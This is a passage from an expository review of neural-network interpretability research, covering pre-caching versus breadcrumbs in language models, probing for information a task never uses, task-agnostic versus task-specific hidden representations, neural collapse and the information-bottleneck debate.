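Researchers can test each part by training a network without it. An attention layer computes a key and a value from each earlier hidden state. The key determines how strongly a later position attends to that state, and the value is the information the later position receives from it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which removes pre-caching by blocking the training signal that would flow back through these keys and values. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their prediction errors no longer change how the network computes those states.

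Rofin and colleagues remove circuit sharing by using one set of weights up to a chosen position and another after it. The second set can still attend to the hidden states the first produced. If training is also myopic, the later part of a sequence cannot affect what the first set learns.

This was tried on two tasks with three possible tokens, A, B and C. In both, the first ten tokens are random. In Majority, the next ten repeat the most frequent token of the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed A. After A B C A B C C A C C, the next ten tokens are all C in Majority, because C appears five times. They are all B in Conditioned Majority, because B follows A twice and C follows it once.

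Nothing can help to predict the random half, so two features that matter for the answers are dispensable there: "the most frequent token so far" for Majority and "the previous token was A" for Conditioned Majority. Two-layer networks predicted the first token of the second half with these accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | No circuit sharing | No pre-caching | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
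| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one step of attention, because the network can count the tokens when it has to give the answer. Conditioned Majority needs two, because the first layer has to mark each token that follows an A before the second can collect the marked tokens. Marking a token never helps the network predict the one after it, so the network can't learn to mark tokens for that purpose at some positions and reuse the skill at others through circuit sharing. Without pre-caching, nothing trains the network to do the first step.

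In both tasks, probes recovered the dispensable feature from the random half least well when pre-caching and circuit sharing were both off, and restoring either one improved recovery. However, the researchers could not tell which part produced the feature in the ordinary network for Conditioned Majority, and they suspect that this network learned a less robust shortcut.

### Squares that do not affect the next move

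Removing part of the gradient changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed to a feature during ordinary training. They trained a network, fitted a probe for the feature, and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. At every update, they calculated how far each part moved the probe's reading towards its value in the finished network:

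influence ≈ (final reading − current reading) × change in reading due to that part

For example, if the reading is 0.4 now and 1.0 in the finished network, a part that raises it by 0.02 has an influence of 0.012. A part that lowers it has a negative influence. The researchers added up these influences over all of training.

They applied the method to a six-layer network trained on random Othello games, using linear probes for the owner of each square, as in earlier Othello studies. They counted an occupied square as useful for the next move if changing its owner would change the set of legal moves. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total influence:

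| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts are positive. This explains why the network represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less well than the others. Probes read them less accurately at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. It also helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves.

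Most of the influence on the dispensable squares came from the shared part. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later, and the same weights track it throughout.

Although the pre-cached influence is small, myopic training, which blocks pre-caching, made an Othello network predict moves less accurately and represent the board much less well. This mismatch may arise because some pre-caching bypasses the chosen hidden state and so counts as shared. Blocking pre-caching also prevents the network from learning early steps that other features depend on, as in Conditioned Majority.

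The sorting of squares is also imperfect. If a move traps discs along two lines, it stays legal when a disc on only one of the lines changes owner. A disc on each line may therefore count as dispensable, although the network needs information about at least one of them. This error would reduce the difference between the two groups, so it is unlikely to have caused that difference. A more serious limitation is that the intervals come from a single training run and only 16 central squares, and Rofin and colleagues found that the influences were noisy and varied during a game.

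### Children's stories without pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues next trained four-layer language models on children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 13 equally likely tokens and choosing among 27.

Simple syntax did not account for the difference between the myopic and ordinary models. Probes for part of speech and grammatical role did about as well on both, and direct influence on these features was much larger than pre-cached influence. This makes sense because a word's part of speech is very useful for predicting what follows it.

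The exception was a feature for a token's relative position in the original story. The models saw only 64-token excerpts, so they had to infer this position from the content. In the middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, and its influence appeared fairly suddenly during training. The researchers conclude that pre-caching matters for more complex properties of a text. That is plausible, but story position was the only complex property they tested, and they did not show that it caused much of the gap in loss.

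### Code at both extremes in Gemma 2

The influence method needs two complete training runs, because the probe's direction is known only when the first has finished. This is too expensive for a large language model. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated the balance between pre-caching and direct learning from the finished network. They removed a feature at a token where it was highly active and calculated

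Q = total change in the predictions after the next token / change in the prediction of the next token

A high Q means that the feature mainly affects later tokens. They measured 14,565 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer.

Q varied more among features related to code, mathematics or text structure than among the rest. A feature for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets had one of the lowest values, 0.002, and a feature for definitions of classes and methods had the highest, about 13,700. Code contains many things that matter only later, such as an opening bracket that a programmer must eventually close. Strengthening high-Q features also made the model write more code.

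Q is a ratio, so it can become very large when removing a feature barely changes the next prediction. Code often has stretches where the next token is almost certain, which could produce high values even if the feature does little to prepare for later tokens. Q also approximates the training signals only for networks close to the finished one, so it can't show what first produced a feature.

Both methods assume that a feature is a single direction in the hidden state. They would be poorly suited to a concept that needs several directions, as an object's velocity did in Liu and Chen's network.

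### Preparation or by-product?

Before this work, Wu and colleagues had asked why a model's hidden states often contain information about tokens beyond the next one. Their pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes features for later use even when they are irrelevant to the next token. Their breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones, so the model computes useful information for later tokens without any training pressure to do so.

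The first experiment used a task in which preparing for later answers clearly helps. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. The answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. A two-layer network can do this by calculating sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, even though the current answer never includes that value, and adding up the stored values when needed.

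Networks with ordinary training learned to store the sines, and those with myopic training performed far worse. This was true even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so that any given sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. The loss was then 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A probe could not have computed the sines itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

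The results for natural language were much closer to the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 124 million parameters:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05, and 1.93 of that reduction remained without pre-caching. Preparing for later tokens also made the present prediction only slightly worse. When the researchers trained a network only for the present prediction, but let it read an ordinary network's earlier hidden states, its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

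The gap of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.76 for the story models. The data, model sizes and amounts of training differ, but the two groups also describe myopic training differently. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues block the error signal after the keys and values, which also prevents the network from learning directly how to read earlier states. Some of the larger gap that Rofin and colleagues found may therefore come from poorer reading of earlier states rather than a lack of preparation.

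Other results from Wu and colleagues favour pre-caching. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest tested. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Extra zeros helped the ordinary network, presumably because it could work on the problem while reading them, but they reduced the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39 to 5 per cent.

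Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one. They added a second position after every token, where the network predicted the next token, while the original position mainly stored information for later. This reduced the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. A control with the same extra positions but no separation of the two jobs also improved, so separation itself accounts for only about 0.02 of the reduction at every size. The two jobs compete, but this comparison gives no sign that the competition grows with scale.

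### What the Gemma correlation leaves open

How far ahead hidden states carry information about later tokens depends on the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that on general text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. Rhymes were an exception, although only one of the models they tested clearly used the information at the line break. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that hidden states carried information only a short way ahead in text generated by a formal grammar, but carried much more about later tokens in networks trained to find paths.

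Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-cached features cause this kind of look-ahead in Gemma 2. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead, then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the part of the hidden state the map used. Features with a higher Q matched less closely. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning.

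The correlation suggests that most of what a linear map can read about later tokens comes from features that help predict the next one, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. The clearest pre-cached feature in the paper's experiments is "the previous token was A", which doesn't identify any future token and so would do little to help a linear map predict one.

It also does not rule out planning, because a plan can affect the next word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue with "an" rather than "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. These features concern a later word but help predict the next one, so Q would tend to classify them as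 direct.

A correlation across thousands of features can also hide individual cases. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it promoted a later token, and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and those in between. By this test, the model did not plan when it completed the carrot couplet, but it did in some programming tasks. In one, it had to calculate a tetrahedral number, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" was active before the model began the formula. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different, incorrect method.

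Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage it. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized for that one error, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistake, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

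## Do networks keep information that the task never uses?

A language model predicts one token after another, so a feature that doesn't help with the next token may help with a later one. A network that classifies a sentence or a photograph gives only one answer, so it has no later use for a property that is irrelevant to that answer. Yet probes can often recover such properties from its hidden states.

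### Tense when every sentence is in the past

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier probes had recovered the tense of the main verb from such networks, and researchers often took such results as a sign of what a network relied on.

To test that inference, Ravichander and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help a network choose between answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze every network and trained a probe on separate sentences to tell past from present. The probe's training and test sentences had no main verbs in common, so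 it couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

They also varied the word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the network's input. Some networks started with GloVe vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text, and others started with random ones. These are the probe's accuracies, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| How the network combines words | GloVe, mixed tenses | GloVe, past only | Random, mixed tenses | Random, past only |
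|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Recurrent, average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Recurrent, maximum of states | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

Whether tense had varied during training made almost no difference. The word vectors mattered much more, accounting for roughly 19 of the 31 percentage points above chance. A probe on a network with GloVe vectors therefore detects information learned in two training tasks, and most of the information about tense comes from the first, which produced the vectors.

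The source of the remaining 12 points is less clear. Training on sentence pairs may have added them, or the probe may have detected words such as "yesterday", which remain distinguishable even when their vectors are random. A comparison with entirely untrained networks would distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that the networks didn't use tense. A network could get a direction for tense from its word vectors, and that direction could affect its answers even though this never helped in training. Ruling this out would require an intervention.

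A second experiment used meaningless strings of letters instead of words. Each string began with a or b, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c later in a random half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance.

Networks with hidden states of 10 numbers did the task as well as networks with 600, but the c was harder to detect in the smaller ones. Spare capacity therefore seems to help irrelevant information persist. A recurrent network changes its hidden state with every letter it reads, and if a change doesn't affect the answer, training does nothing to reverse it.

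### What probes can read before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before and after training. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every place in an image. Each image in the study showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each network learned to name only one of these three properties.

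A linear probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture well above chance. In a second set of images, many small copies of one letter formed the outline of a large, different letter. A probe on the untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance.

Training made the target property easier for a probe to read, unless the probe already scored perfectly on the untrained network. The other properties became harder to read, though the probe's accuracy on them stayed above chance. A researcher who examined only the trained network might therefore think that training had added information about these properties, when it had reduced it.

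Probes could read colour most easily from the untrained networks, then shape, then texture, and this order also predicted which properties the networks would learn to represent best. When colour and shape always went together, so that either was enough to give the answer, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. In some layers of AlexNet, shape even became harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Similarly, when shape and texture always went together, the trained networks represented shape better than texture.

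Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments separates information that passes through a network from concepts that the network has to compute. The input was 32 bits. The first 16 contained a property that a weighted sum could detect, and the other 16 one that required an exclusive-or. When one group of bits was useless for the answer, a probe on the last hidden layer could still recover the value of a single bit in that group about 80 per cent of the time. Probes could also still read the weighted-sum property when it was useless. They could reliably read the exclusive-or property only in networks that relied on it, and more flexible probes did little better.

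These networks were small and trained on only 256 examples, but copies and simple mixtures of the input can survive by default, while a concept that takes several steps to compute seems to need some training pressure to form. The owner of a square in Othello depends on a long series of moves, so a network's representation of it is unlikely to be just left over from the input.

Random layers can provide enough information to solve simple puzzles. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, gave networks five pictures in which one property, such as the number, size or colour of the objects, changed steadily. Each network had to choose the sixth picture from four options. It started with new random weights for every puzzle and adjusted them for only ten steps, using just the five pictures.

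On average, the networks chose correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They did almost as well, at 57 per cent, when Barak and Loewenstein left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent when they froze the later layers instead. The random convolutional layers must therefore have passed on usable information about number, size and colour.

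The ten steps also strengthened the output's correlation with properties irrelevant to the puzzle, though less than with the relevant one. This is the opposite of the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found. A likely reason is that random units responding to the number of objects often respond to their size too, so strengthening those units' connections makes the output correlate more with both. Ten steps may also be too few to separate the two properties.

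### Number-selective units without learning

In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that a network trained to classify photographs had units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots, much as some neurons in monkeys do, although nobody had trained the network to count. The finding seemed to show that learning to recognise objects produces a sense of number.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined the evidence for number-selective units. The original test used 336 patterns of 1 to 30 items, in three styles that differed in the items' size, spacing and shape. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number but not with style, either alone or in combination with number. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6 per cent) passed. When Zhang and Wu applied the same test to a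 network with random weights, 12.8 per cent passed.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, also found units tuned to number after randomly shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* looked for units selective for objects such as beds and chairs in a randomly initialised network. Selective units in a trained network are therefore not by themselves evidence that training created them.

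Zhang and Wu go further and argue that the object-recognition network has no number-selective units at all. When they increased the number of test images for each combination of number and style from the original 7 to 20, the share of units that passed fell to about 2 per cent. With 80 images, it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

Part of this fall may come from the test itself. A unit passes only if the test finds no effect of style, and a test with more images can detect smaller effects. Suppose a unit follows the number of dots closely but also responds slightly to their size. It could pass with 7 images and fail with 80, even though its response to number is the same. So the network may still have information about number even if no units pass.

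In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), Brandes, Groot and Alhama trained some networks to recognise everyday objects and others to count the objects in an image, then tested them with 16,000 images. Only 19 units in the last layer of the counting network passed the test for selectivity for number, compared with 147 in the object network. Yet the counting network could distinguish the 16 numbers fairly well, scoring 0.64 out of 1 on familiar kinds of object, while probes on the object network did poorly at every layer. The counting network must represent number mainly through patterns across many units, which a test of single units misses.

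Units can meet the criterion even with many images. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to count dots, about 60 per cent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But that network had trained on the same three styles of pattern, so it had learned to ignore the differences that the test measures.

The counting network also contained information that its task did not require. Brandes and colleagues could identify the type of object from the network's early layers, especially the second, but not from its later ones. In the second layer, this information seemed largely tied to the relation between the number of objects and their size, so it may not have been a general representation of what the objects were.

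Training seems to change how networks represent number, even if it doesn't create the first number-selective units. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that such units in an untrained network mostly preferred numbers near the ends of the range, and that their responses varied more than those in the trained network. Units that respond only to how much there is in a picture would show the same preference. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, researchers trained a network on number and then disabled the units that had been number-selective before training. Those units were not critical to what the network had learned.

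The evidence on whether learning to recognise objects helps with number is mixed. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that groups of units in a trained AlexNet represented the number of objects in real scenes in a way that groups in an untrained AlexNet did not. Brandes and colleagues found almost no number information in their object network, but they point out that telling apart 16 closely spaced numbers is harder than telling apart the six widely spaced ones in another study that did find it. To show that training created a concept of number, researchers therefore need to compare trained and untrained networks on patterns across units as well as on single units.

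### Position from the edge of the picture

A network's design can also supply information that is hard to read directly from the input. Convolutional networks trained to classify photographs can encode where each point is in the picture, even though they apply the same filters everywhere. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) showed this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* by freezing such networks and training a small readout to produce the same pattern for every photograph, a gradual change in brightness from left to right. The readout can do this only if the hidden states indicate how far across the picture each point is.

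The readout's pattern correlated with the correct one at 0.742 for the network VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. When the readout received only the photograph, the correlation was 0.012. On plain black images, which contain no clues about position, the correlation was still 0.751 for VGG-16 and 0.987 for ResNet-152.

Islam and colleagues trace this position information mainly to zero-padding. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a border of zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. Filters near the edge respond differently because of the zeros, and each later layer can carry the effect further inwards. This would also explain why position was easier to read from deeper layers of VGG-16, with a correlation of 0.101 for the first block of layers and 0.657 for the fifth.

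Removing the padding from VGG-16 reduced the overall correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the network had learned its weights with the padding in place. A second test avoids this problem by adding a border of zeros to the readout alone, without a trained network. The border raised the readout's correlation from 0.012 to 0.274, and a double border raised it to 0.397.

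These networks may use position for their task, however. Birds tend to appear in the sky, for example, so position could help a classifier recognise them. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 to label each part of a picture, a task in which position matters, it scored 23.1 per cent with padding and 12.3 per cent without. They didn't test whether the photograph classifiers also used position.

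### Learning about categories while estimating distance

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) report experiments suggesting that variety in the training data is another source. They rendered 1.3 million pictures, each showing an object from one of 117 categories in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained networks of the same design on these pictures, some to estimate the object's distance, others to estimate its position in the picture or its rotation, and others to name its category.

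Despite these different targets, the networks' early and middle layers were much alike. Xie and colleagues measured whether two networks represented the same pairs of pictures as similar. In these layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than networks with the same target but different starting weights. Networks with different targets diverged in the late layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

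In networks trained on distance, position or rotation, a linear probe could also read the object's category from the early and middle layers about as well as it could in networks trained on category. The probe usually did much better on the networks trained on those other properties than on untrained ones, so training had added information about a property that was not a target. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training had reduced such information.

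The pictures probably explain much of the difference. In Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, the properties were easy to read from the start, so training had little to add. When the background is busy, a network has to separate the object from its surroundings before any of the object's properties become easy to read, and doing this for one property can help with the others. Xie and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys that fit this explanation. When objects appeared on complex backgrounds, their position, size and pose were easier to read from a late area of the brain's object-recognition pathway than from earlier areas. A network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern.

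To test the role of variety, Xie and colleagues made another training set with the same number of pictures but only one category of object. Networks that learned distance, position or rotation from all 117 categories represented category better in their intermediate layers than networks that learned from one. Similarly, networks trained on pictures with objects in many places represented position better in their intermediate layers than networks trained on pictures with the object always in the centre, even when position was not the target. In the last two layers of networks trained on category, however, variety in position made position harder to read.

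This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, the test pictures contained all 117 categories, so the networks trained on one category had never seen most of the objects. Their hidden states may have represented unfamiliar objects worse in general, not just their category. Second, category may have been useful for the task. As Xie and colleagues point out, an object's rotation is defined relative to a standard view of that object, so it helps to know what the object is. Its shape could also help a network judge distance from how large the object looks. In those cases, the network would be using category as an intermediate concept, but only an intervention could show whether it did. Category is less obviously useful for finding an object's position in the picture, so the position result is the best candidate for incidental learning.

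Pretraining and padding are well-established sources of information that the final task doesn't need, because removing them lowered probes' scores. The input is an equally well-established source for simple properties, which probes can recover even from networks with random weights. Variety in the data is a plausible fourth source, but the evidence for it is less direct.

All of these experiments used networks far smaller than current language models. If spare capacity helps irrelevant information survive, as the experiment with strings of letters suggests, larger models may retain more of it. A language model adapted to a new task also starts with what it learned in pretraining. To find out what the new task added, a researcher would have to compare the adapted model with the same model before adaptation, because a comparison with a randomly weighted model would also include what the model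 learned in pretraining.

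## How do these representations differ from ones shaped only by the task?

Hidden states can hold information that a task never uses, so two networks with identical outputs can have very different internal representations. In the simplest kind of network, we can calculate exactly how much of the representation the task determines.

### Same output, different hidden states

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output, and let the target be x₁. The units are linear, so each one passes on the weighted sum of what it receives. The inputs vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. Two sets of weights that solve the task perfectly are:

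| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (x₁, 0) | (x₁, 5x₂) |
| Readout weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output | x₁ | x₁ |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 |

Network B's second unit responds to x₂, but its readout weight is zero, so the output ignores it.

Researchers often compare networks by asking which inputs have similar hidden states. One measure of similarity multiplies the corresponding numbers in two hidden states and adds the products. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same target. In Network A both have the hidden state (1, 0), so their similarity is 1. In Network B they have the hidden states (1, 5) and (1, −5), so their similarity is 1 − 25 = −24. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have opposite targets, and their similarity is −1 in Network A but 24 in Network B. Network B's hidden states therefore group inputs mainly by x₂, which has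 no effect on its output.

The networks also differ in how well they tolerate small changes to their weights. Suppose the two readout weights shift by random amounts ε₁ and ε₂, each with variance σ². Network A's output then has an error of ε₁x₁, with variance σ². Network B's has an error of ε₁x₁ + 5ε₂x₂, with variance 26σ², because the noise connects the useless unit to the output. By contrast, noise in the input x₁ changes both networks' outputs equally, and noise in x₂ affects neither. When the weights are unchanged, the two networks make the same prediction for every new input, so no test of accuracy could tell them apart.

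### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that minimises the training error of a linear network with one hidden layer. The result holds for any training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. They then picked out three families of solutions that also keep something else as small as possible, measured as a sum of squares:

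| Family | What it also minimises | What determines the similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | the particular weights |
| Least-squares | the overall map from input to output | the particular weights |
| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activity plus readout weights | the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | all the weights | the training data |

Network A belongs to all four families and Network B only to the first two. To separate the first two families, we need a third input, x₃, that is always zero in training. A general linear solution could output x₁ + 7x₃, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₃ isn't zero. A least-squares solution gives x₃ no overall effect on the output.

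Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data completely determine its pattern of similarities between inputs. They call it task-agnostic if the pattern also depends on which of the equally good sets of weights the network has. Network B's representation is task-agnostic because changing its weight of 5 to 2 would change the similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from −24 to −3 without affecting the output.

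Networks with the same task-specific representation can still differ in their individual units. A network with the hidden state (0.6x₁, 0.8x₁) and readout weights (0.6, 0.8) also outputs x₁, and its squared weights also add up to 2. Its units differ from Network A's, but every pair of inputs has the same similarity as in Network A, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the first two families have, using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden states, plotted as points, outline an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden states. The minimum weight-norm solution mixes this pattern with the similarities between the inputs. A task-specific representation therefore need not copy the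 target's structure.

### Which pressures favour a task-specific representation?

Random noise in the weights raises the expected loss of a linear network by an amount that depends on its hidden activity and readout weights. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, Braun and colleagues show that

expected loss = (total squared hidden activity + total squared readout weights + constant) / 2P

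where P is the number of training examples. Only minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible, so the solutions that best tolerate noisy weights are always task-specific.

Neither good generalisation nor tolerance of noisy inputs has this effect, because both depend only on the overall map from input to output. Networks with the same map can have very different hidden states, as Networks A and B do. This is consistent with the finding that hidden features can reduce the number of examples a network needs, because Braun and colleagues compare solutions that already fit the data.

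They also do not analyse which solution training reaches, but the two-input example gives some idea. If training started from Network B, the error would be zero, so no weight would change and the useless weight would stay at 5. If we also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, as Hinton did with the family-tree network, the useless weight would fall from 5 to about 0.25 after 1,500 updates, since no error signal would raise it again. Starting with small weights has a similar effect, because a useless weight that starts near zero is likely to stay small. Such training choices can make a representation more task-specific than the task requires.

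This distinction matters when comparing networks. A linear map can turn Network B's hidden state into Network A's by dropping the second number, but no map can recover x₂ from Network A's hidden state. When Braun and colleagues tried to predict one network's hidden states from another's, the score depended mainly on which families the networks belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function. They also varied a network's weights at random among perfect solutions. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs on the training data never got worse.

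### Elephants in a digit classifier

Most networks have nonlinear units, and no one has fully described the solutions for such networks. Braun and colleagues therefore trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. When a network was trained from small starting weights, images of the same digit produced similar hidden states. The researchers then adjusted its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

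That edit preserved the network's classifications but not necessarily its exact outputs. In a stricter test, they used four edits that leave the outputs on the training images unchanged and measured how noise affected the error on test images:

| Edit | Extra harm from noisy inputs | Extra harm from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale a unit's incoming weights and undo this in its outgoing weights | no | yes |
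| Add units with outgoing weights of zero | no | yes |
| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | no | yes, but less |
| Change weights that respond only to input patterns absent from training | yes | no |

Network B is an example of the second edit, since it is Network A with a useless unit added. Duplicated units did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the edits raised the test error.

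The results for nonlinear networks match the linear theory but support a weaker conclusion. Digit classifiers can have task-agnostic hidden states, and the versions tested were more fragile, but a different task-agnostic solution might still be robust. The researchers made the task-agnostic versions by editing trained networks, so the tests don't show that ordinary training would produce them.

### When each class shrinks to a point

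In some classifiers, by contrast, the last hidden layer retains almost nothing except the answer. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described this as neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers long after the networks could classify nearly every training image correctly. The last hidden states for images of the same class moved closer to their average until each class was almost a single point.

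The class averages also became equally far from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair as measured from that centre. For C classes, the cosine of this angle was close to −1/(C − 1), which gives the widest angle that C directions can all have between them. That angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The readout weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its average, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average.

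If collapse were complete, a probe on the last layer could recover only the class of a training image, not other details such as a cat's position. But training only approaches complete collapse, and collapse is less complete on new images. Earlier layers may also still contain these details.

Even a nearly collapsed layer can hold information that is not in the labels. In 2023, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into five and trained a network on the merged labels. The last hidden states for each merged class seemed to have collapsed, yet a clustering method largely recovered the original ten classes from the small differences that remained. The training labels did not distinguish the two original classes in each merged pair, so the final output did not need this information. Earlier layers may still have used the distinction to recognise the merged class.

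### Does training compress the input?

Neural collapse suggests that networks discard whatever their task doesn't need. The information-bottleneck account made a similar claim about hidden layers in general. It treats a good hidden state T as one that keeps little information about the input X but much about the target Y, and so makes

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

as small as possible. Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much the target matters. In exclusive-or with four equally likely inputs, the input contains 2 bits and the target 1. A hidden layer that merges (0,1) with (1,0) has three possible states, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which amount to 1.5 bits. It has discarded half a bit about the input without losing anything about the target.

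Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that training has two phases. In small networks with 12 binary inputs, the hidden layers first gained information about the target, then lost information about the input over a much longer period. They attributed this compression to the random fluctuations of gradient descent on small batches of data, and proposed that it explains why deep networks generalise. If they were right, long training should remove most information that the task doesn't need.

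In 2018, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues challenged each part of this account. They found a compression phase in networks whose units' outputs level off at both ends of their range, but generally not in networks with ReLUs. Some networks that did not compress still generalised well. Compression also appeared when gradient descent used all the data at every step, which removes the random fluctuations.

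Part of the difficulty is measuring information in a network without noise. Twelve binary inputs have 4,096 combinations. If each one leads to a slightly different hidden state, the hidden state identifies the input and contains all 12 bits. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained lower values by sorting each unit's activity, which lay between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins. Activities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 then count as the same, although the next layer still receives three different numbers. As weights grow during training, more activities move towards the ends of the range and fall into the same bin. The measured compression can therefore come from the shape of the units' activation function and the choice of bins.

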